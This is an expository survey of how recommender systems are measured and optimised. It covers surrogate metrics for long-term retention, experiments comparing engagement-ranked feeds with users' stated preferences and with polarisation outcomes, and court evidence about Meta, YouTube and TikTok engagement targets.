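*Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (Rohde, 2024) is more pessimistic. Rohde argues that engineers have no principle for telling which of two proxies is better before an A/B test, so each new recommender is a guess. Learning from past tests at least partly addresses this problem. Instead, he proposes training recommenders directly on the reward that A/B tests measure, but if a test lasts two weeks, that reward is also a proxy for long-term results.

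### How often short tests get the direction wrong

Most of the workshop's participants thought that short-term results are usually a good enough guide to long-term ones, in which case all this effort is unnecessary. They had rarely seen an effect change direction between the short and the long run, and suspected that published work overstates the problem because reversals make better stories. The simplest surrogate is the short-term version of the long-term metric, such as visits this week for visits in six months. Sigerson and colleagues call this an "autosurrogate" and report that it is often hard to beat. Participants also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a metric changed and lose trust in an index that nobody can explain.

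The best published evidence comes from 200 A/B tests at Netflix. In 95% of them, the launch decision after two weeks was the same as the decision after two months. This is reassuring, but agreement can be this high even when many launches are mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 changes fail at both dates, ten succeed after two weeks, and only five of those still succeed after two months. The decisions agree in 95% of cases, although half of the launches were mistakes. Some effects, like that of ad load at Pandora, also take much longer than two months to appear.

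Effects often change in size even if they keep their direction. At Pinterest, a test of badges, the markers that tell users something new is waiting, raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow, such as the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users, which takes about a month to reach half its final size. If this effect follows the usual exponential curve, it reaches only about 15% of its final size after seven days. A team can correct for this by multiplying its seven-day result by 6.7, but that also multiplies the noise, so the team would need about 45 times as many users to detect the effect at seven days as to detect the full effect.

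The reversals that do occur are concentrated in a few areas. Participants named changes to the quality or relevance of content, some pricing experiments, and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave. Several of the published cases concern quality:

- Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active than other users.
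- When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, before the rise described in an earlier section.
- Bing deliberately made its results less relevant in an experiment. People put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often.

The Bing experiment provides evidence of a later loss of users, which was only inferred in the case of the ranking bug. In each of these cases, a short test judged by activity would have favoured the worse product.

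Facebook saw a similar result with notifications. According to a 2022 post by Meta's analysts, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, Facebook stopped sending some users notifications that were unlikely to be relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, so an ordinary, shorter test would have led Facebook to keep sending the notifications. After a year, however, they were spending more time on it than the control group. A plausible explanation is that people learn to ignore notifications when most are useless, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor advertisements.

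These areas are few, but they matter a lot for recommenders because ranking is largely about the quality and relevance of content. It is also hard to say how rare reversals are in general, because companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, whether good or bad, and reserve long tests for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce, and conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

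### Surrogates as rewards

People can use a surrogate to decide what to launch, and engineers can also put it into the reward function. In the reward function, it matters more that the surrogate causes the outcome, because the system is trained to raise the surrogate in any way it can.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, used short-term measures to predict long-term results at Google, on a platform with billions of users. They followed two million people who visited rarely, and five months later only about 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors. A system that learned only from this outcome would get almost no feedback, and could not tell which of hundreds of recommendations had led someone to visit more often.

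They therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicted the change, such as the range of topics people watched, how often they rewatched something, and how soon they returned to each page of the site. Using only the first four weeks of data, their model could distinguish a future frequent visitor from someone who stayed an occasional visitor 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to between 57% and 63% when they compared only people who had watched a similar number of items. The diversity of topics and the time between visits to the homepage were consistently among the best predictors.

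They measured diversity by entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of a person's viewing over two weeks that each topic makes up. They then multiplied the usual reward for each item a user watched by

exp[5 × (*D* after the item − *D* before it)]

If someone has watched nine cookery videos and then watches one on gardening, *D* rises from 0 to 0.33 and the reward is about five times as large. After 99 cookery videos, the same gardening video raises the reward by only about a third. The system earns nothing for a video the user doesn't watch, so it can't gain by recommending random topics.

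The second surrogate multiplied the reward by up to 11 if the user came back to the homepage within a set time and watched something properly. Wang and colleagues tested both surrogates in live experiments with the REINFORCE algorithm from the previous section. Rewarding diversity improved the platform's main measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the gains grew during the experiment. Rewarding homepage visits made people visit more often, mainly those who had rarely visited before.

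The live tests are much better evidence than the predictions. Wang and colleagues argue that a measure which predicts well in many random samples of users is more likely to be a cause, but a hidden factor such as free time would also be present in every sample. The diversity result is also more informative than the homepage result. The homepage system was rewarded for return visits, so more return visits show only that it met its target, whereas watching more topics would not obviously bring people back.

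### Learned weights at ShareChat and Alibaba

Companies can also use surrogates to set the weights in a ranking score, rather than having people set them. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how the social media company ShareChat did this on two short-video platforms, each with over 160 million monthly users. Like X, the platforms ranked videos by a weighted sum of nine predicted actions. Before that, engineers had chosen weights that made the sum correlate with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests.

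To learn better weights, the team varied them randomly across 4.5 million users for three weeks and recorded what the users did. It could then estimate how any new set of weights would perform by giving more importance to users whose random weights had been close to that set. Jeunen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate and chose the weights with the highest result. Without the penalty, this choice would favour weights that had been lucky, which is the regressional failure described in an earlier section.

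Retention was too noisy for this. The estimate for the new weights was compatible with an increase in retained users of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could achieve. The team therefore used a "learnt reward", a combination of measures trained on past A/B tests to miss as few effects and misjudge the direction of as few effects as possible. It then tested the resulting weights on new users for two weeks. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the change in each metric.

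| Metric | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Share of users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

On both platforms, the system raised the number it was trained to raise. Retention also rose on platform B, but it did not detectably change on platform A, where the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.07%. The learnt reward may have followed retention only loosely on platform A, or a real gain may have been too small to detect. Next-day return is itself a short-term measure, and neither test lasted long enough to show whether people stayed for months.

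Alibaba went further and let the weights differ between searches, for example between a search for a phone and one for socks. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model for the company's shopping search that aims to maximise what each user spends over four days. The model starts from 17 predictions about each product, such as the probability of a click, or the probability that a click leads to a purchase above a certain price. A network called the actor then weights each prediction based on the user and the search. The system adds the resulting score to its existing ranking formula, which stays the same for everyone.

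A second network, the critic, estimates a user's four-day spending from their characteristics and from the average score of the products they saw. The obvious way to train the actor would be to favour scores that go with high spending. But rich customers may see expensive products and spend a lot whatever the ranking does. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the actor to maximise a difference:

estimated spending if the user's average score were 5% higher − estimated spending at the actual score

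When Zhang and colleagues trained the actor on this objective and a second one that stabilises training, the critic estimated that a 5% higher score would raise spending by 5.3%. When they trained it on predicted spending instead, the estimate was 2.2%. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the same critic guides the training and evaluates the result. The critic also learns from ordinary records, so its estimates are causal only if the user's recorded characteristics account for everything important that affects both the score and spending, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

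In a 41-day live test, spending was 0.36% higher than with a conventional score based on predicted spending per product. Clicks also rose by 0.36%. Purchases rose by 0.12%, so the average purchase was about 0.24% more expensive. The test did not include a version trained on prediction alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the causal objective and how much from the flexible weights.

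The paper's title refers to long-term user value, but four days is shorter than many A/B tests. Spending per user is also close to average revenue per user and shares its weaknesses. The weights depend on the objective engineers choose. When Zhang and colleagues set four-day clicks as the goal, the actor put 99.9% of the weight on the probability of a click. When the goal was spending, that share fell to 40%, and about 21% went to the probability that a click leads to a purchase above 1,000.

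### If the prediction were perfect

A company with a surrogate that perfectly predicted six-month retention would no longer accidentally launch changes that damage its own business. Users would often benefit too, because clickbait, irrelevant notifications and poor search results eventually drive people away. The best argument for retention as a target is that people can leave a service that wastes their time, and a company that measures for long enough will notice.

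Engineers often treat retention as evidence that users are satisfied. Jeunen and colleagues write that it is typically seen as a strong indicator of satisfaction. Wang and colleagues write that as people's experience improves, "we imagine users will return to the platform more often". That is reasonable, but to infer satisfaction from retention, they need the converse, that people who return more often are having a better experience.

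People also return for other reasons. Suppose a language app tests two changes, and each raises six-month retention by one percentage point. The first explains grammar better. The second shows a count of consecutive days of use that resets if the user misses a day, and some people keep opening the app only to keep their count. A perfect surrogate for retention would give both changes the same score. Someone may also stay on a social network they dislike because their friends are there, or keep a subscription because they forgot to cancel it.

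Some services lose users by serving them well, as when a dating app quickly finds someone a partner or a job site finds them a job. A company like this that optimizes a short-term proxy might help its users by mistake, but if it could predict retention perfectly and optimized for that instead, it would stop making those mistakes. Retention also doesn't measure harm to other people, so a loyal audience for false claims about vaccines counts as a success.

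The surrogate index can predict any outcome that a company has recorded for enough people, so none of this is a flaw in the index itself. The outcome could be people's answers to a survey a year later about whether the service was worth the time. The index would make such surveys more practical, because it needs the long-term answers only in the past records, not in every test. A company could survey 20,000 people once a year and use their answers to judge thousands of experiments, although surrogacy would have to hold for those answers, as it must for retention. The companies that deployed the systems described above chose visits, usage or spending as the outcome.

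## Experiments that compare engagement with what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets to find out whether they wanted what their feed showed them. In February 2023, each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological list reflects whom the user chose to follow but not what Twitter predicted they would engage with, so the difference between the lists measures what the ranking adds.

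Participants rated the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
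| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from Twitter's ranking seems angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed 63% of the time. By the same conversion, people would prefer the ranked tweet 52% of the time overall, but only 45% if both tweets were political.

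Political tweets in Twitter's ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to whichever side the author opposed, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Because readers may misjudge an author they disagree with, the team also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' content, and the results were similar. However, the tweets in Twitter's ranking also made readers slightly happier.

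The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling through a feed skips many of them. Their feelings about the other party just after reading a tweet may not have lasted until the next day.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets, with the ten each person most wanted to see. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and broke ties at random. Someone who said yes to eight tweets, was indifferent to seven and said no to five would get all eight "yes" tweets and two of the seven "indifferent" ones, chosen at random.

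The list ranked by stated preference was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's ranking. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The list was also less hostile, but nearly all of that change came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. In this experiment, ranking by stated preference therefore served the user better than ranking by engagement, but it may not do much for the public if each side still reads insults about the other.

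When the team changed the rule to break ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the list contained far less hostility, and readers did not see more from their own side. In the example above, this would affect only the choice of two tweets from the seven that the person was indifferent about, so the user would lose nothing they asked for.

All of this was a simulation with about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Nobody used the third list as a feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it or stopped coming back.

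### Values and replies

People can also want something in general without asking for it in specific cases. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The team then correlated each person's order of values with the order in which X's ranking promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

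Posts from the accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between those values and what the ranking promoted from these posts was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

This is probably because different actions carry different information. The values expressed in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. A ranking formula that weights replies heavily, as Twitter's did in 2023, could therefore count an objection as interest and show the user more posts like the one they objected to.

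Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they have little evidence on replies, which made up about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 actions they recorded from 149 people. People can also want to read posts that express values they rank low, as when a conservationist follows a mining company's plans. But if the hypothesis is right, X's later decision to count a reply as ten likes instead of 27 was an improvement.

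### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and his colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a largely chronological feed. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The new feed changed how much political content people saw, but the researchers, who published their results in 2023, found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshares or showed less content from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

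With the chronological feed, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Meta's usual ranking includes measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

X users can choose between a ranked feed, which is the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Three quarters of these users had previously used the ranked feed.

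Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these topics. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

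Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Someone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts, so much of the ranking's influence remains in the chronological feed. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had used ranked feeds before. But Gauthier and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that the asymmetry arose because people who had chosen a chronological feed react differently from those who had kept the default. It also can't show whether the conservative shift came from predicted engagement or from something else in X's ranking.

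### Experiments with new rankings

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one aspect of the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, whereas a chronological feed changes many at once. The study, published in *Science* in 2025 under another title, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in summer 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Each treatment had its own control group.

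People who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them rated it 2.5 points colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so that effect may have been very small. Moving flagged posts down had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although the rates of liking and reposting were slightly lower. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones, which helps explain why moving them down reduced engagement so little.

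The largest test so far is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. It covered 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The team picked three new rankings through a competition and added two of their own:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
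- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues estimate that this equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. Individually, only the second ranking and the added news had statistically significant effects. The study found no effect on well-being, empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence. People who saw the added news did not know more about the news.

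The rankings reduced daily use per person by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking had therefore not maximised time spent. X can improve its feed for the public without losing usage, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and posts that challenge stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that these additions may have pushed out posts people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage had no significant effect on users' reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

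### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detectable effect | 20% less time on Facebook, 10% less on Instagram |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | Higher |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No clear change |
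| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | Other party 2.1 points warmer | No clear change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points narrower | Lower on Facebook and Reddit, higher on X |

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In the Twitter audit, participants reported their reaction to each tweet, and such reactions can fade quickly. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 while using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Opinions on current events also seem easier to change than feelings about a party, which people may have held for decades.

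The alternative feeds differ even more. Turning off Meta's ranking also removed its quality filters, and people still followed accounts they had started to follow under the old ranking. Moving hostile posts down targets only the posts researchers suspect of causing harm. So it is not surprising that a chronological feed did not reduce polarisation, while a feed with less hostility reduced it slightly.

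A week on X had at least as large an effect as six months on three platforms, so duration explains less than one might expect. This may be partly because Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X every day and only in the browser, while people in the longer study could keep using unchanged feeds on their phones. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because one covers only warmth towards the other party.

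The effects are also small enough for an experiment to miss. By the first section's rule of thumb for sample sizes, a simple comparison would need about 22,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that large changes moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which does not rule out an effect of this size. The null results on persuasion by YouTube-style recommendations, described in an earlier section, do not rule one out either.

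### Ways to measure value

A company that wants to rank posts by what users value has to estimate how much each user would value each post. The most obvious way is to survey users about individual posts and use a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does. One platform in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Predictions this weak are unreliable for any one post but can still help in choosing among many. If predictions and answers were jointly normally distributed, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would score about half a standard deviation above average in users' actual answers.

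Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers. On five-point scales most people answer 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives as options, up to "absolutely outstanding". The choice of question can also introduce the company's own judgement. Former Facebook employees claim that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

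In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political content partly by predictions of whether users would say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Representatives of several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. According to the paper, there is no known clear public evidence on this. Two of its authors worked at Pinterest, but it reports most unpublished results without naming the platform, so readers can't tell which reflect Pinterest's experience.

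Users can express a clear wish at any time through controls such as a button to hide a post, but on most platforms only a few percent use them. Low use does not prove that people are content with the default. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Even rarely used controls can help improve ranking. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3%. But people also report or block posts to hurt an opponent's reach, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

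Quality labels, such as those from YouTube's paid raters, score a post regardless of who sees it. Most of the workshop's participants believed that using many such labels raises long-term retention, as it did in Facebook's two-year experiment in the previous section. Platforms can also look at who engages. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that appealed to people of different politics tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

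Another approach infers value, which can't be observed directly, from several kinds of behaviour that are each imperfect evidence of it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) built a model that does this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and ran it on Twitter with millions of users. As an invented example, suppose half the posts in a feed are worth the user's time. The user likes 20% of the worthwhile posts and 5% of the others, and replies to 4% and 6% respectively. A like then raises the probability that a post was worthwhile from 50% to 80%, while a reply lowers it to 40%. A formula that counts a reply as ten likes would treat replies as strong evidence of value when here they are evidence against it.

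Because the value is hidden, the percentages can't come from behaviour alone. Designers first have to decide what they mean by value and what would count as evidence of it, and Milli, Belli and Hardt make that decision an explicit step. They checked the result by qualitative evaluation, which is weaker evidence than a live test of whether users were better off.

### The case for engagement

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their survey answers, because people give up nothing by answering and may not do what they say. A man who says in a survey that he wants more foreign news may be describing how he would like to behave, or giving the answer he thinks the researcher wants. If he skips the foreign news every evening for a year, his behavior is considerable evidence against continuing to recommend it.

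Engagement data also covers nearly all users, while surveys and controls reflect only the minority who use them. It reflects changes in taste as people's behaviour changes, whereas an old survey answer may be out of date.

People use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms reported similar experiments in which time spent and retention stayed lower for months or years.

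The critics' own studies support part of this defence. Twitter's ranking did slightly better than a chronological feed at showing people tweets they said they wanted. On X, what people liked and reposted fitted their values well. When Stray and colleagues gave people feeds that experts had designed to benefit society, their experience got slightly worse. Anyone who prefers those feeds to the users' choices has to explain why the experts should decide.

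But the defence is stronger for some kinds of engagement than for others. Users who like or bookmark a post are choosing in its favour, while a reply may be a protest and a pause may be the kind of impulse that Kleinberg and colleagues model. Participants at the workshop had found that longer and more deliberate actions predicted retention best. The comparison with a chronological feed is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can keep ranking by engagement and still give survey answers more weight, as Milli and colleagues propose. By users' own account, Twitter's ranking of political content did worse than no ranking, so the case for changing the weights there doesn't depend on overruling users.

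## What court records show about the companies' own targets

An experiment can show how a feed affects people, but not whether the company expected or wanted that effect. Companies rarely publish the goals they set for their teams, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, where plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. American states, school districts and individuals have filed thousands of cases that accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, of designing their products to keep young people hooked. The companies deny this.

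Misleading thumbnails spread when YouTube maximised views. This was an unintended effect of the metric, which the company soon replaced. A better metric helps in such cases. But a company may also know that a target harms some users and keep it because it brings in what the company wants, and then a better metric doesn't help.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old Californian, called K.G.M. in court papers, brought the first individual case to reach a jury. She had used YouTube since age six and Instagram since age nine or eleven (accounts differ), and blamed them for her depression and other problems. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner Google negligent. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million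 in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The jurors had to decide whether K.G.M.'s compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, and whether the platforms' defective design had directly caused her distress. Social media did not have to be the only cause. The companies pointed to medical records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

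Her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. A claim about ranking is harder to separate from content, because ranking determines which posts people see. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors not to base their decision on content. In June she refused the companies a new trial, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of content, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

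The jury ruled on the design of two products, not on a ranking score or any metric. Design and metrics are connected because companies use A/B tests to choose features as well as ranking weights, and a team that wants more viewing time has a reason to launch autoplay. But the verdict would stand even if Meta and YouTube had added these features for reasons other than raising a metric.

The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. YouTube appealed soon afterwards. Meta maintains that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media.

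No second jury has ruled on an individual's claim. The next plaintiff settled with three of the companies and then dropped the claims against Meta without a settlement, according to *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (The Straits Times, 2026). A trial of two more teenagers' claims ended in settlements on 2 November, during jury selection or shortly after it. The next test cases should begin in March, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026). A New Mexico jury and judge have ordered Meta to pay about $942 million, but that case concerned the sexual exploitation of young users rather than targets for engagement.

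### Goals for time spent

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent on its apps. When he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals but had since changed its approach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximize screentime* (2026). The dates fit his account, because the emails came before Facebook announced its move away from time spent in January 2018.

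*Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes a 2022 list of "milestones" that projected a rise in average time on Instagram from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were not goals, only what Meta expected to see if it did good work. Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram, had also written that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg said Meta used time spent as a proxy for how well Instagram was doing against competitors.

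A forecast becomes a target when it affects what a company launches or whom it rewards. A rise of 15% over three years could be either a forecast or a target, though "stretch goal" is hard to read as a forecast. The 2021 disclosures showed that Facebook's points for interactions affected what it launched. The jury exhibits that reporters described include no equally direct evidence that Instagram rejected improvements after 2018 because they reduced time spent.

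*Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) reports that Mosseri once made the total time teenagers spent on Instagram a company goal. WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes a document with a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

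He also estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, because most have little money to spend. That is a good answer if the company cares about this year's revenue per user. Parents and campaigners reply that Meta wants teenagers because they may stay for decades, so the relevant measure is lifetime value. For example, if a 13-year-old brings in $1 a month for five years and $10 a month after that, and 99% of users stay from each month to the next, over 90% of the expected revenue comes after the user turns 18. According to an internal document from 2018, the company had to bring teenagers in as "tweens" to "win big with teens".

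Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube engineer discussed earlier, testified the following week. Lanier asked him about YouTube's "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. He had long argued that time spent is evidence of value, so he could defend the goal and still give that answer. But YouTube introduced its surveys because people sometimes regret the time they spend watching.

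Goodrow added that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure, since viewers should find what they want quickly. This is convincing about the time people spend choosing a video, but it doesn't answer the complaint that autoplay keeps people watching without choosing what comes next. Lanier also showed internal papers that cited outside research on the harm of watching for too long. They suggest that people at YouTube had read about the risk, but not that they had measured it among their own viewers. Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said the company had added timers and prompts to take breaks for this reason.

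Zuckerberg's main defence was that people would stop using a product that gave them a bad experience. This argument is weak because users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues also leave a bad product, but only after the platform has cut their benefit almost to nothing.

### The audit Facebook did not carry out

The federal cases in northern California have produced documents about what Meta's staff knew. Filings that became public in February 2026 show that Facebook researchers proposed in autumn 2018 to audit features that might lead to compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scroll and notifications about likes. Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* that the researchers wanted to publish the results and bring in outside experts. They suspected that some features promoted "frequent, automatic, undesired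 behaviors", and thought Facebook should encourage frequent use only where it gave people real value.

The company never carried out the audit. The documents don't establish why, but they record some of the doubts. Employees worried that one proposed expert, the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris, might recommend changes that product teams would refuse to make. A second document, on how to present the audit, listed a possible loss of engagement among the trade-offs. It also expressed the hope that the audit would pre-empt regulation, so the interest was partly defensive from the start.

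Meta's spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw replied that the company had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and to default settings that pause teenagers' notifications overnight. In May 2019 Meta did publish a survey of 20,000 users. About 3% of U.S. respondents reported "problematic use", meaning they felt a lack of control and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. The rate was highest among teenagers and young adults. The researchers recommended making it easier to take breaks and possibly sending fewer notifications.

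Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that problematic use, which he described as using something more than you feel good about, is different from clinical addiction. The 2018 researchers agreed that there was no medical diagnosis of Facebook addiction, and asked what the real problems were. The medical question matters little for judging a metric, because time spent includes hours that users regret whether or not a doctor would call them addiction.

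The survey can't show how much of the problem Facebook's design caused, since people with troubled lives may both use Facebook more and sleep worse. Separating the design's effect from that of troubled lives would take experiments on the features, which Facebook could have done, since it runs A/B tests all year. The feared loss of engagement might also have been temporary, as it was when Facebook later cut irrelevant notifications.

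### TikTok's tests of safety features

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to show people fewer long runs of distressing videos. It kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to measure whether the safer feed reduced use. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts this from Bloomberg, which first reported it on 4 August 2026 from a sealed TikTok document of March 2023. One of these users was a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's own review found that nearly three quarters of the videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules, and that almost 10% did break them. The review links what he saw to the experiment, but it can't establish that the videos caused his death.

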